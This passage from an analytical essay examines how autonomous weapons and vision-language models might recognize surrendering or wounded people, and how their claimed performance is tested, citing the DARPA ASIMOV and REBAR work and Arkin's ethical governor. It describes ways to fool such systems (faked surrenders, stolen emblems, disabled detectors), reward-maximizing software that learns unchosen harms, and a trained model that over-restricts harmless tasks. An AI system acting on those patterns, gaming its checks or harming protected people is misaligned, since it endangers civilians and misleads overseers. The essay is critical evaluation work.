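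*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes using pose estimation to recognize protected people who have no emblem. The team, mostly from the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, suggested labeling ordinary and thermal drone footage and training a network on it to distinguish people who are wounded or surrendering from soldiers lying in ambush. They also suggested identifying combatants and treating everyone else as protected, which fits the presumption of civilian status in Protocol I. They had not yet trained such a network.

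In *ATRACT*, the British researchers Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing injury recognition. They used a small drone to film cadets acting out an arm injury, a head injury, limping, collapsing, crawling and running. The cadets also wore chest sensors that recorded their heart and breathing rates. Using the video and sensor data together, their system identified the right action 85.7 percent of the time.

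This figure is weak evidence of what a weapon could do. An enemy soldier doesn't wear the attacker's chest sensor, and Ahmad and colleagues describe visual evidence alone as brittle. The cadets were also healthy, so for three of the actions the researchers altered the sensor data to match the injury each cadet was acting out, using a model trained on intensive-care records. The classifier may have learned to detect these alterations, which would not help it with a real casualty.

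DARPA's Triage Challenge tests robots and drones on actors playing casualties. In 2025, DARPA gave points for correctly identified injuries and deducted them for wrong reports. The leading team scored 536 in one run and 192 in the other, while one team scored nothing. The scores rank the teams but don't show what share of the injuries each team found. For the 2026 final, DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* sets out separate scores for finding casualties, assessing them quickly, examining their injuries and measuring their vital signs.

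There appear to be no published error rates for detecting surrender. A network could certainly learn to recognize raised arms in clear footage, but nobody seems to have measured how often it would recognize them in footage from an attacking drone, or how often it would classify someone who was still fighting as surrendering.

### Which limits from 2019 have fallen

When Swett and colleagues presented the proto-conscience, they listed several weaknesses of AI on the battlefield. Today's best models have overcome some of them.

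| Limit in 2019 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The most advanced reasoning systems in use followed fixed if-then rules | Fallen: models follow instructions in ordinary language and handle cases that no rule covers |
| Each system solved one narrow problem | Fallen: one model can assess hazards, count tools and read gauges |
| No understanding of context | Largely fallen for everyday hazards, but models still struggle to compare actions in the same setting |
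| Difficulty predicting the effects of an action | Partly fallen: in 2025 the best models judged an action's effect on the risk of injury correctly 74 percent of the time |
| Difficulty recognizing behavior and predicting intent | Partly fallen for behavior, not shown for hostile intent |
| An operator could see only a confidence score | Partly fallen: models give reasons, though these can be misleading |
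| Small changes to an image could change its label | Still a problem |

Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build in Asimov's laws because the laws are in English, and asked, "how the heck do you program that?" Developers can now put such rules into a model's prompt as written. According to Johns Hopkins APL, engineers at the laboratory where the proto-conscience originated once had to program each step of a robot's task, but the laboratory's newer software plans the steps itself.

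Written rules can still produce odd results. In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, a model objected to cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing, though the researchers note that some people would agree.

### What a weapon's sensor makes harder

The best results come from large models looking at clear images, usually from nearby. A weapon may have neither.

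Distance alone can make a morally salient feature, such as a raised arm, undetectable in an image. Suppose a thermal camera has 512 rows of pixels and a vertical field of view of 40 degrees. At a distance *D* it covers a height of 2*D* tan 20°, or about 146 meters when *D* is 200 meters. Each pixel then covers about 28 centimeters. A standing man is about six pixels tall, and his arm is narrower than one pixel, so software could not reliably detect whether he has raised it. At 20 meters he would be about 63 pixels tall. A zoom lens would help, but it might leave the people around him out of the picture.

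Thermal cameras work at night and make warm bodies stand out, but they don't record color. A painted red cross can disappear if it is the same temperature as the canvas around it. A rifle that nobody has fired recently or a white cloth that someone is waving may be equally hard to see.

Some evidence is hidden from any camera. In the Tech Briefs video *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions*, a member of the Triage Challenge says that medics often roll a casualty over to check the back for blood, which the robots don't do. Trees, smoke and walls can hide a whole person.

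An attack drone may also have only a few seconds, which is too little time to tell an unconscious man from one who is keeping still. The rules in DARPA's *Challenge Event 1*, from 2024, gave teams 20 to 30 minutes to assess the casualties on a course and let them approach to within one meter. At 30 meters per second, a drone would travel more than 22 meters in the 0.75 seconds by which Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the last chance to intervene.

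A weapon with no radio link can't use a model in a data center, so its model must be small enough to run on board. In the test by Cui and colleagues, Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, went ahead in 75 percent of the sequence tasks where it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called for help. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a larger model built for robots, did so in 88.3 percent. Training on 40,000 examples cut the Qwen model's rate to zero, but the trained version also restricted 71.9 percent of the harmless sequence tasks, up from 10.5 percent before training.

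Finally, people will try to deceive the system. Soldiers can already fake surrender to a human enemy, but a gesture that reliably stopped every drone would be much more tempting to fake. Hinck and colleagues raise the same concern about electronic emblems that would call off an attack automatically. A human might notice that a supposed hospital is full of artillery, but a missile programmed to obey the signal would still turn away. Hinck and colleagues also considered putting radio tags on all portable weapons and treating anyone without a tag as protected. Every manufacturer would have to take part, and an army could protect its fighters simply by removing the tags. Attackers could also cheat by switching off the detector and blaming a software fault.

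### Does a correct label track the right feature?

A model can give correct labels by detecting a proxy instead of the feature that matters. For example, a test set might contain 100 images of soldiers surrendering, 95 on a road and 5 in a trench, and 100 of soldiers fighting, 95 in a trench and 5 on a road. A network that answers "surrendering" when it detects a road and "fighting" when it doesn't would label 95 percent of the images correctly. If someone edited the images to put each soldier against the other background, its accuracy would fall to 5 percent.

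Controlled edits to an image can show whether a model relies on the morally relevant feature. Its answer should change when an edit alters only that feature and stay the same when an edit alters everything else.

The live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues included an informal version of the first test. A user asked about using a tool, which was a knife, on whatever was on a cutting board. The model gave a score of 0 percent for breaking its rules when the board held a banana and 92 percent when it held a hand. It was clearly responding to the difference, but this was only one pair of images, and in another trial the same system objected to cutting the banana.

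Park and colleagues ran a larger test, with less favorable results. They first had another model check what each explanation relied on. In 54 to 79 percent of the cases where people had needed the image to reach their judgment, the tested model's explanation relied on the text alone or on no evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, although it almost never invented visual details. They then replaced the image with a gray patch and asked for a new rating. Ratings often stayed the same even when the explanation had seemed to depend on the image.

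They caution that this measures how sensitive a model is to its input and doesn't reveal what happens inside the model. A drone would receive less text than these models did. But it might receive a briefing, and a model told that it is watching an enemy convoy could give the briefing more weight than the image. The human crew that doubted the reports of children in Uruzgan made a similar mistake.

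*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) altered inputs without altering the moral situation, so any change in a model's verdict was a sign of instability. It describes the models' morality as "fragile". *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related weakness and criticizes earlier image benchmarks for not controlling visual details systematically. A model that judges a kitchen scene differently because of an irrelevant detail might also judge a surrender differently because of snow or an unfamiliar uniform.

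Edited images can test whether a system responds to raised hands rather than to roads or uniforms, but not whether it detects the intention to surrender, because editing an image of a man doesn't change whether he has given up or is luring soldiers into an ambush.

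## Testing a claim that the system works

Suppose a manufacturer tells a defense ministry that its drone recognizes surrendering soldiers with 95 percent accuracy. The official who has to accept or reject the claim needs more than this figure, because a worthless detector could be as accurate as a useful one.

### What 95 percent accuracy can mean

Suppose the drone observes 10,000 enemy soldiers, 100 of whom are surrendering, and the detector classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. It finds 95 of the surrendering soldiers and misses 5. It also raises false alarms for 5 percent of the other 9,900, or 495 people. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16 percent, are correct.

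The result depends on the base rate *b*, the share of people who are surrendering. If the detector finds a share *s* of them and raises false alarms for a share *f* of everyone else, then:

share of alarms that are true = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *s* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.05, the same detector gives these results on average:

| Surrendering, out of 10,000 | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
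|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 499.5 | 2% |
| 100 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 450 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 250 | 95% |

Researchers often test detectors on collections in which about half the images show the feature, because they need enough examples of it. A manufacturer could truthfully report that 95 percent of the alarms in such a test were correct, and the ministry would then find that most alarms in the field were false.

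How much this matters depends on what an alarm does. If it makes the drone hold fire, the 495 false alarms mean the drone spares one in 20 of the fighters it could lawfully have attacked, which an army might accept. If each alarm goes to a human operator instead, the operator may stop taking them seriously, because five out of six are false. The misses are the most serious errors, since each could lead the drone to kill someone the law protects.

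The official therefore needs separate figures for misses and false alarms. A program that never reported a surrender would be right about 9,900 of the 10,000 soldiers, or 99 percent, but would miss all 100 surrendering soldiers it was supposed to protect.

### How many trials are enough

The ministry might demand a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. If a detector misses a share *p* of surrenders and the trials are independent, it has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n* of getting through *n* surrenders without a miss. The official wants *n* to be so large that a detector with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5 percent chance of doing this:

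0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 2,995.

The manufacturer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a miss to support the claim at 95 percent confidence. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is below 3/*n*, so a hundred would support only a claim that it is below 3 percent.

Each of these trials needs someone who is surrendering. If 1 percent of soldiers were surrendering, the drone would have to observe about 300,000 of them to encounter 3,000 surrenders. If it missed one, the manufacturer would need about 4,740 trials in total. Even a good detector, one that missed only 1 surrender in 2,000, would have just a 22 percent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a miss.

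Battlefield trials are seldom independent, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials would. Imagine a test with 3,000 video frames of 30 surrenders, 100 frames for each. If smoke hides a man's arms in one frame, it probably hides them in the next. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of frames per surrender and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With *ρ* at 0.5, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 59 independent trials. Even if the system made no errors, the test would support only the claim that its miss rate is below about 5 percent.

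Surrenders can also resemble each other when the men belong to one unit and surrender in the same snow. Enemy soldiers will adapt, for example by faking whichever gesture made the drone hold fire. A software update can change the detector so much that earlier trials no longer apply. Many misses go unrecorded because the only person who knew he was surrendering is dead.

### DARPA's ASIMOV program

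The most ambitious public attempt to test such weapons is ASIMOV, a program of DARPA, which also runs In the Moment. ASIMOV develops tests but no weapons, and is meant to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), defines military operational values as principles, standards or qualities "that are considered important" and that guide military personnel in operations, but it doesn't specify who has to consider them important. It ties the tests to military doctrine, the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and it calls adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the program. A commander can intend something unlawful, so a test also has to establish whether the law or the commander's intent takes priority.

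DARPA wanted something like the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how mature a technology is. The Pentagon's five principles for AI require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and a weapon would get an autonomy readiness level for each one. To make this possible, developers would have to give testers access to the software's intermediate steps as well as its final decisions.

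The plan had two 12-month phases. In the first, the teams would break the principles down into things a computer can measure and build simulators to generate scenarios. The second, which was optional, would add harder scenarios, such as enemies who abuse the law's protections or civilians close to a target, and the government might compare the simulations with data from real sensors.

DARPA also set targets for the tests themselves. *Coverage*, the share of scenarios that a test can measure, had to reach 80 percent in the first phase and 95 percent in the second. *Repeatability*, the share of trials in which the test returns the correct level, had to rise from 68 to 95 percent. But DARPA's example counts matching scores. If 30 of 50 similar scenarios get the same score, repeatability is 60 percent, even if that score is wrong.

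A bigger limitation is that the program doesn't focus on detection, and the claim that a weapon has a proto-conscience is mainly a claim about detection. DARPA acknowledges that simulated data can't fully reproduce what real sensors record, and explains that it wants to study how weapons reason about ethical scenarios rather than how well they detect objects. A weapon could therefore score well in simulation and still fail to detect a raised arm through a real thermal camera.

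### Seven contracts and what came of them

In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. The New Republic reported a budget of $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025. It also quoted a philosopher from a rejected team who found it absurd to ask RTX, formerly Raytheon, to work out the ethics of weapons it would make.

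One team, CoVar (2024), planned to represent scenarios as knowledge graphs and use them to rate how ethically challenging each scenario is. Duality AI (2025) supplied a simulator to CoVar and Kitware. Deane-Peter Baker led the University of New South Wales team, which worked with Arizona State University. He said in ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* that international debate had stayed general, whereas this project would evaluate particular systems.

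Two Lockheed Martin engineers worked with the roboticists Ronald Arkin and Alan Wagner on a score that rates law and ethics separately. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that a 0 means the proposed use of the weapon is illegal, a 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers stand for percentage improvements over that minimum. Letters record ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as an A for deliberately trying to reduce civilian harm. The test case is an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, an apartment building on another and a taxi on a third. Because law and ethics are rated separately, good marks for honor can't make up for an illegal attack, but it's unclear what a 20 percent improvement over the legal minimum would mean.

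Saab and MIT planned to use a language model to change scenarios step by step, putting the system under increasing ethical stress. Two leaders of that team also worked on *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested a related method on power grids, fire rescue and traffic routing. The method searches for informative test cases by having a judge repeatedly choose the better of two outcomes. Human judges are expensive, so *SEED-SET* used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in their place and put the criteria for judging in its prompt. Parashar and colleagues note that such judgments have no ground truth. A ministry that used the method would partly be measuring how closely a weapon's choices match GPT-4o's judgments.

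The fullest results are in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded study by a team that includes Kitware. It uses the readiness levels and five principles from the ASIMOV call. The team simulated a drone that searches for military targets, such as a mobile radar, and marks them. They ran it in 215 configurations with different numbers of civilians at different distances. The drone usually accomplished its mission and was good at classifying bystanders and enemies, but that ability did not stop it from often marking targets near civilians, even in easy scenarios. The team concluded that it should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be.

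The score for ethical difficulty is easy to misread. Its worked example is about finding vehicles, and the factors are daylight, rain, fog and altitude, which affect how easily a vehicle can be seen. A tank parked beside a school on a sunny afternoon would be an easy case by those factors, though deciding whether to attack it could be very hard.

Failing a check can also raise a system's score. In another example, a system passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and scores 30, the lowest of these, with 100 percent confidence. In a second run it fails the easiest check, which the framework then drops from the calculation, so the score rises to 50 while confidence falls to about 67 percent. Diller and colleagues chose this method to track successes and failures separately, but an official who read only the score would prefer the run with the failure.

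DARPA's *ASIMOV* program would finish around the end of 2026 if the contracts began in late 2024 and DARPA went ahead with the second phase. DARPA does not appear to have announced whether it did, or to have published a finished benchmark. The program's page describes the program's aims but reports no results.

### Is there a scale for ethical difficulty?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative". He thinks people develop moral character over a lifetime by making some poor decisions and learning from them, which is unlike practicing chess billions of times. This is a good reason to doubt that a simulator can give a machine moral character. It is a weaker objection to testing, because a tester can count how often a weapon marks a target beside civilians without assuming that the weapon has moral character.

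A more serious difficulty is that any overall score has to weigh different values against each other. Akay, Tolley and Abbass, also of the University of New South Wales, give an example with invented data in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025). They rate the use of an autonomous weapon in two scenarios for force protection, which stands for military advantage, and for proportionality. The first scenario gets 15 and 4, the second 8 and 10. Three formulas for choosing the weights then give different results:

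| Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The ranking reverses when the weight on force protection falls below 6/13, or about 0.46. The simulated data do not show whether the weight should be above or below that value. Of the three formulas, only the one that favors the second scenario uses a human expert's prior judgment.

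Akay and colleagues weight each rating by how much it varies. They reason that if casualties are high in every scenario, casualties contribute less to the decision and should count for less. That makes sense for choosing among options that would all kill about the same number of people, but it would be a very bad way to decide whether any of them is acceptable.

DARPA's design partly avoids this problem by using separate levels for the five principles instead of one total. But a team still has to combine many measurements into each level. The second phase also rewards *compactness*, which means using as few measurements as possible, and this pressures teams to drop distinctions that might matter.

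"We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," program manager T. J. Klausutis said in DARPA's announcement, adding that the subject was too important not to try. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. These are reasonable arguments for doing the research, but they give a ministry no grounds to rely on a score before the research has succeeded.

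### Language models and the law of war

Language models are easier to test than complete weapons, because researchers can describe a situation in writing and compare the model's answer with the law. Most safety tests for these models cover civilian uses, but *ARMOR 2025* (2026) presents a benchmark for military ones.

The simplest test is to make an unlawful request and see whether the model refuses. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts that invited violations of the law of war, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts, and the best, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused more than 98 percent.

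These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. But a targeting system will rarely receive an explicit order to attack civilians. It is more likely to be ordered to attack a convoy and have to work out that one of the trucks is carrying wounded people. A high refusal rate is weak evidence that it can do this.

*WARBENCH* (2026) comes closer, with 136 scenarios that test whether a model's decisions comply with the law of war. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0 percent for compliance and Llama-3.2-3B scored 31.0 percent. Models that refused more often did not reliably comply more. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but the gap still matters for weapons because Llama-3.2-3B, unlike Claude, is small enough to run on a drone's own computer. With only 136 scenarios, even a perfect score would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 2.2 percent, and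 only if the scenarios were independent.

Testing a model with single questions may miss problems that build up over time. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) therefore places several models in a multi-turn simulated conflict and measures the legal and moral risk of the targets they choose. A model that refuses to bomb a hospital when asked outright might still accept slightly more civilian harm each turn, until it approves an attack it would have rejected at the start.

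Written scenarios also include details that the model would otherwise have to notice for itself. If the text mentions a man with his hands up, the model only has to know the rule. In Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), leading models had to identify targets in mostly computer-generated drone images, and they often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. The study did not specifically evaluate compliance with the law of armed conflict.

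### Better than whom?

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that a machine only has to make fewer mistakes than people do. That could mean fewer than the law allows, fewer than trained soldiers make in a fair test, or fewer than armies make in war.

The law sets no permitted error rate. Article 57 of Protocol I requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that their targets are lawful. An army that could have kept a radio link open and had a person check the image may have broken this rule by skipping the check, even if its drones make fewer mistakes than the average soldier.

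A ministry could compare the machine with trained soldiers by giving both the same footage and the same few seconds to decide. The test would need to be large, because if the soldiers missed 12 of 200 surrenders and the machine missed 8, the difference could easily be due to chance. The test could also be unfair to the soldiers, because in a trench they can shout at a man to come forward and see what he does, which they can't do with footage.

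The lowest standard to hold the system to is how soldiers actually behave. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In a 2006 US Army mental health survey of troops in Iraq, about one in ten soldiers and Marines reported having mistreated civilians or damaged their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half agreed that all noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. This evidence shows that people misread what they see under pressure and sometimes harm civilians knowingly, but there appears to be no reliable figure for how often soldiers fail to recognize a surrender.

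Without a measure of how well people follow the law of armed conflict, the claim that machines would do better is a guess. An applicant to the ASIMOV program told The New Republic that in theory an AI could follow that law far better than people, but gave no data. A separate project at the US Military Academy at West Point might eventually provide some. *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) describes training software that gives human commanders' decisions an "ethical score" for how well they follow the law. The score is the software's confidence that a decision is lawful, so it depends on how accurately the software applies the law, and the project has not reported commanders' scores.

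Using actual conduct as the standard also rewards poor discipline, since an army with undisciplined soldiers could approve a worse machine than its neighbor could. And a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer wrongful deaths. If a drone made half as many mistakes per attack as soldiers do, but was so cheap that the army attacked ten times as often, there would be five times as many mistakes.

### Signs that a test has missed the point

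An official who reads a manufacturer's test report can look for these warning signs:

- The report gives one accuracy figure and no separate rates for misses and false alarms.
- Half the people in the test were surrendering, and nobody recalculated the results for a realistic base rate.
- The report counts thousands of frames or simulated flights that come from only a few scenes.
- The test supplied the facts that the system was supposed to notice. Diller and colleagues can replace a drone's vision with perfect information about the scene. This helps them find errors of reasoning, but a result from that mode says nothing about what the drone would have seen.
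- An average hides the failure that matters. If a system always passed 42 checks and always failed a 43rd, on sparing bystanders, its average would be 98 percent.
- The "difficult" scenarios have worse weather, but no harder moral or legal questions.
- A language model graded the answers, and nobody compared its grades with those of military lawyers or people from the area where the army will use the weapon.
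- Nobody tried to deceive the system, for example with a fake surrender or a stolen red cross.
- The manufacturer chose the scenarios and could adjust the system until it passed them.
- The army will buy a different system from the one in the test, with a cheaper camera or a smaller model.
- The test ended when the detector raised an alarm, so nobody checked whether the weapon held fire.

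## Connecting what the system notices to the decision to fire

A detector that recognizes a surrendering soldier protects him only if its output can stop the weapon. In the REBAR simulations, the drone classified bystanders well but still marked targets next to them. Engineers can connect detection to firing in four ways. They can have the detector warn a human, who decides whether to fire. They can let the detector block a shot but never order one. They can penalize the software during training for harming protected people, so that it learns to avoid harming them. Or they can let the software weigh everything it has detected and decide whether to fire.

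| Connection | What it needs from perception | What a miss costs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to a human | A sign worth checking, early enough for someone to check it | Little if the human is still watching, a life if not | People ignore the alarms, or stop looking for themselves |
| Veto | A yes or no for each prohibition | The weapon fires unless another rule stops it | Nobody wrote the rule that the case needed |
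| Learned penalty | Correct records of harm in training, then recognition of similar cases | In training, the software learns a bad habit; in use, it acts on one | The software learns a trade-off that nobody chose |
| Full delegation | Everything that bears on the decision, including military advantage | The software reasons well from incomplete facts | No separate check catches a bad judgment |

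### How much designers have to foresee

Lin and colleagues use a distinction they credit to Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines*. A robot has *operational morality* if its designers foresaw the situations it would meet and programmed a suitable response to each. It has *functional morality* if it can assess moral considerations itself and respond to them. Operational morality could be enough for a gun that shoots only at missiles over the open sea, but probably not for a drone over a village, because nobody can list in advance everything that people there might do.

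A veto is a form of operational morality because people write every prohibition, while full delegation requires functional morality. A learned penalty falls between the two because designers choose what to penalize but not how the software will act in a new case.

Lin and colleagues give three reasons why operational morality will not be enough for many robots. Robots are becoming more autonomous, people will use them in settings their designers didn't anticipate, and engineers can't predict how complex software will respond to new inputs. The last two could equally be reasons to keep armed robots out of unanticipated settings, because an engineer who can't predict how a program will treat unfamiliar inputs has little reason to trust its moral assessments of them.

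### A veto: Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known veto is the *ethical governor*, which Ronald Arkin developed with US Army funding and named after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe how it checks each shot that the robot's other software proposes:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
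2. It compares these statements with prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the shot.
3. It checks whether the rules of engagement require an attack. If they don't, the robot holds fire even though an attack would be lawful.
4. It looks for a way of attacking that keeps the expected civilian harm proportionate, and holds fire if it finds none.

In logical notation, the robot may fire only if:

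*D* ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ … ∨ *F*ₙ) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₘ) ∧ *P*.

Here *D* means the system has identified the target with enough certainty, each *F* is a violated prohibition, each *O* is an obligation to attack, and *P* means the attack is proportionate.

The team tested the governor in a simulation loosely based on a real event. A drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where it has permission to attack. Its software proposes to fire, as it does whenever it identifies an enemy. The governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocks the shot and reports the reason to the commander.

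This shows that the logic works when the inputs are right, but not that a drone could recognize a cemetery. Arkin and colleagues assume that the system identifies targets accurately, which they admit the technology of the time couldn't do in most situations. The governor also blocked the attack only because of where the mourners stood. If they had buried their comrade in an open field, the landmark rule would not have stopped it.

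Perception failures have opposite effects in different parts of the formula. If the system can't identify the target, *D* is false and the robot holds fire. If it fails to detect the cemetery, the matching *F* is also false, and the robot may fire. A lack of evidence for protection therefore counts as permission. A stricter version would require positive evidence that each prohibition doesn't apply, such as a clear view of a man's hands. It would hold fire far more often, especially in smoke or at long range.

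The watchdog program from the Johns Hopkins laboratory works on a similar principle, with its own access to the robot's sensors and controls. That separation guards against faults in the main software but not against what the sensors miss. If the camera can't resolve a raised arm, neither program will detect the surrender.

A veto's clear advantage over a warning is speed. McNally (2014), in *Seeking the ethical robot*, reports a talk in which Arkin imagined a weapon that detects a school bus in the last few seconds of its flight, too late to ask anyone. Arkin, who thinks robots could one day fight more humanely than people, told Army researchers, "I don't know how to program a robot to be good". Constraints could still make a robot refuse to strike. A veto also cannot cause a strike by itself, although commanders who trust it might use the weapon where they otherwise would not.

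### Guilt as a running total

Arkin and colleagues added an *ethical adaptor* to deal with harm that the governor fails to prevent. They modeled it on guilt, by which they mean a number in the software and no feeling on the robot's part. After a strike, the robot compares the actual damage with its prediction. If the damage is significantly worse, the number rises by:

*a*(∞·*f* + 1·*c* + 50·*x* + 25·*s*).

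In this formula, *f* is the number of friendly casualties and *c* is the number of civilian casualties. The other two terms measure how far civilian casualties (*x*) and damage to civilian buildings (*s*) exceeded what the target's military importance allowed. The factor *a* falls from 1 to 0.5 as the mission becomes more important.

In the simulation, an unmanned helicopter on a mission of medium importance estimated that its first strike would harm no civilians. The strike killed two and badly damaged a building, so guilt rose by 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75. This exceeded the limit for the helicopter's most destructive weapons, and the adaptor switched them off. A second strike with smaller weapons caused more civilian casualties and raised guilt to its maximum of 100. The adaptor then disabled all remaining weapons until an operator overrode it or people reviewed the mission.

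The adaptor worked as intended, in that each mistake left the helicopter less able to make another. But it acts only after someone has died, and only if it receives information about the death. In the simulation, troops on the ground reported the two killings. The adaptor can't restrict an attack drone that destroys itself in its first strike, though it could restrict other drones if they shared that drone's total.

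Arkin and colleagues call the weights arbitrary placeholders, but the formula's structure matters whatever their values. A civilian death that the robot predicted and the target's importance allowed adds at most one point before scaling. With the simulation's weights, it would take at least 134 such deaths to reach 100, but only one friendly casualty. A person who felt guilt this way would feel it mainly for miscalculating, and would feel less of it for the same deaths on a more important mission.

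### Penalties and delegated judgment

The Johns Hopkins software that receives penalties for breaking mission rules also has to learn to predict the effects of its actions. The laboratory suggested using it with a watchdog, as two layers of protection.

Software that maximizes its score will risk a penalty when the reward is high enough. Suppose it gains 10 points for destroying a target and loses 100 for killing a civilian. If *q* is the probability that a strike kills one civilian, the software gains on average whenever 10 − 100*q* > 0, so it will fire at any risk below 10 percent. The designers may never have discussed whether a 10 percent risk is acceptable.

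If the simulator used in training doesn't count a wounded man in a ditch as protected, the software earns points for shooting him and learns to do it again. This learned behavior is much harder to find and correct than a faulty written prohibition.

The case for delegating the whole judgment starts from the limits of simple prohibitions. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz imagines a designer who gives a robot a list of forbidden actions. The robot may then do nothing, which can also be wrong. If the designer forbids inaction as well, the robot will sometimes find every option forbidden and need a way to choose the least bad one. Its ordinary measure of usefulness may not reflect how serious each wrong is, so Scheutz concludes that robots need moral reasoning built into their decision-making.

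This argument is weaker for attack drones than for care robots, because attack drones can usually hold fire without wronging anyone. It applies better to weapons that protect people. An air defense system over a city may have to either let a missile through or shoot it down above houses, and a veto that always favored holding fire could lead to civilian deaths. Filler similarly argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that commanders do not stay innocent by refusing an AI system that would have spared civilians.

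### How much doubt should stop a shot?

Unless a detector is perfect, somebody has to decide how likely it must be that a person is protected before the weapon holds fire. Let *p* be that probability, *L* the cost of a wrongful killing and *H* the cost of wrongly holding fire. Firing has an expected cost of *pL*, and holding fire has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H*. The weapon should therefore hold fire when:

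*pL* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently *p* > *H*/(*H* + *L*).

If *L* is 99 and *H* is 1, the threshold is 1/100, so the weapon may fire only if the chance that the person is protected is no more than 1 percent.

The surrender detector from the previous section, with its 5 misses and 495 false alarms among 10,000 soldiers, 100 of them surrendering, shows how much depends on these costs. With *H* at 1, the total cost of three policies is:

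| *L* | Threshold | Fire at everyone | Fire unless there is an alarm | Never fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 400 | 515 | 9,900 |
| 99 | 1% | 9,900 | 990 | 9,900 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 999,900 | 50,490 | 9,900 |

When *L* is 4, the policy with the lowest total loss is to ignore the alarms and shoot all 100 surrendering soldiers. When *L* is 99, it is to obey the alarms. When *L* is 9,999, the army should not use the weapon there, because the loss from even five misses is too great. The detector is equally accurate in all three rows, and people make the moral judgment when they choose the ratio of *L* to *H*.

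The threshold also requires accurate probabilities. To support a claim that fewer than 1 percent of the people the detector clears are protected, a tester would have to examine about 300 of them without finding one who is protected.

The legal presumption of civilian status makes no exception for valuable targets, but in the formula a higher *H* raises the threshold. If *L* stays at 99 and a target is worth 11 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 1 to 10 percent, so the weapon can fire with ten times as much doubt about who the person is. A designer could avoid this by using the same *H* for every target. Read literally, the presumption rules out firing when there is any doubt, which would make *L* infinite and mean the weapon practically never fired at people. Any looser reading implies a ratio of *L* to *H*. For example, an army that disregards up to 10 percent doubt is treating a wrongful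 killing as nine times as bad as sparing a fighter.

Critics object that such costs have no common scale. Filler argues that proportionality requires a human to weigh values that cannot be measured against each other, and that replacing this judgment with calculation leads to negligence or willful blindness. Scheutz gives the example of a robot that calls for help instead of carrying a badly wounded person to a hospital, because carrying him would use too much energy. Intuitively, no amount of energy should count against his life.

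A defender of the formula can reply that any weapon that fires without certainty applies some threshold, and that every threshold implies a ratio even if nobody writes it down. Critics can accept this and still object that the ratio may only describe the choice of threshold, not justify it. A commander might choose 1 percent because a careful soldier would hold fire at that level of doubt, without believing that 99 missed opportunities are as bad as one wrongful death. Calculating the ratio would still be useful, because a military lawyer who would accept "a small risk" might not accept nine to one.

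### The human who receives the warning

A warning leaves the decision with a person, who may tend to rely on automated advice more than it deserves (*automation bias*) or to reject it even when it is good (*algorithm aversion*).

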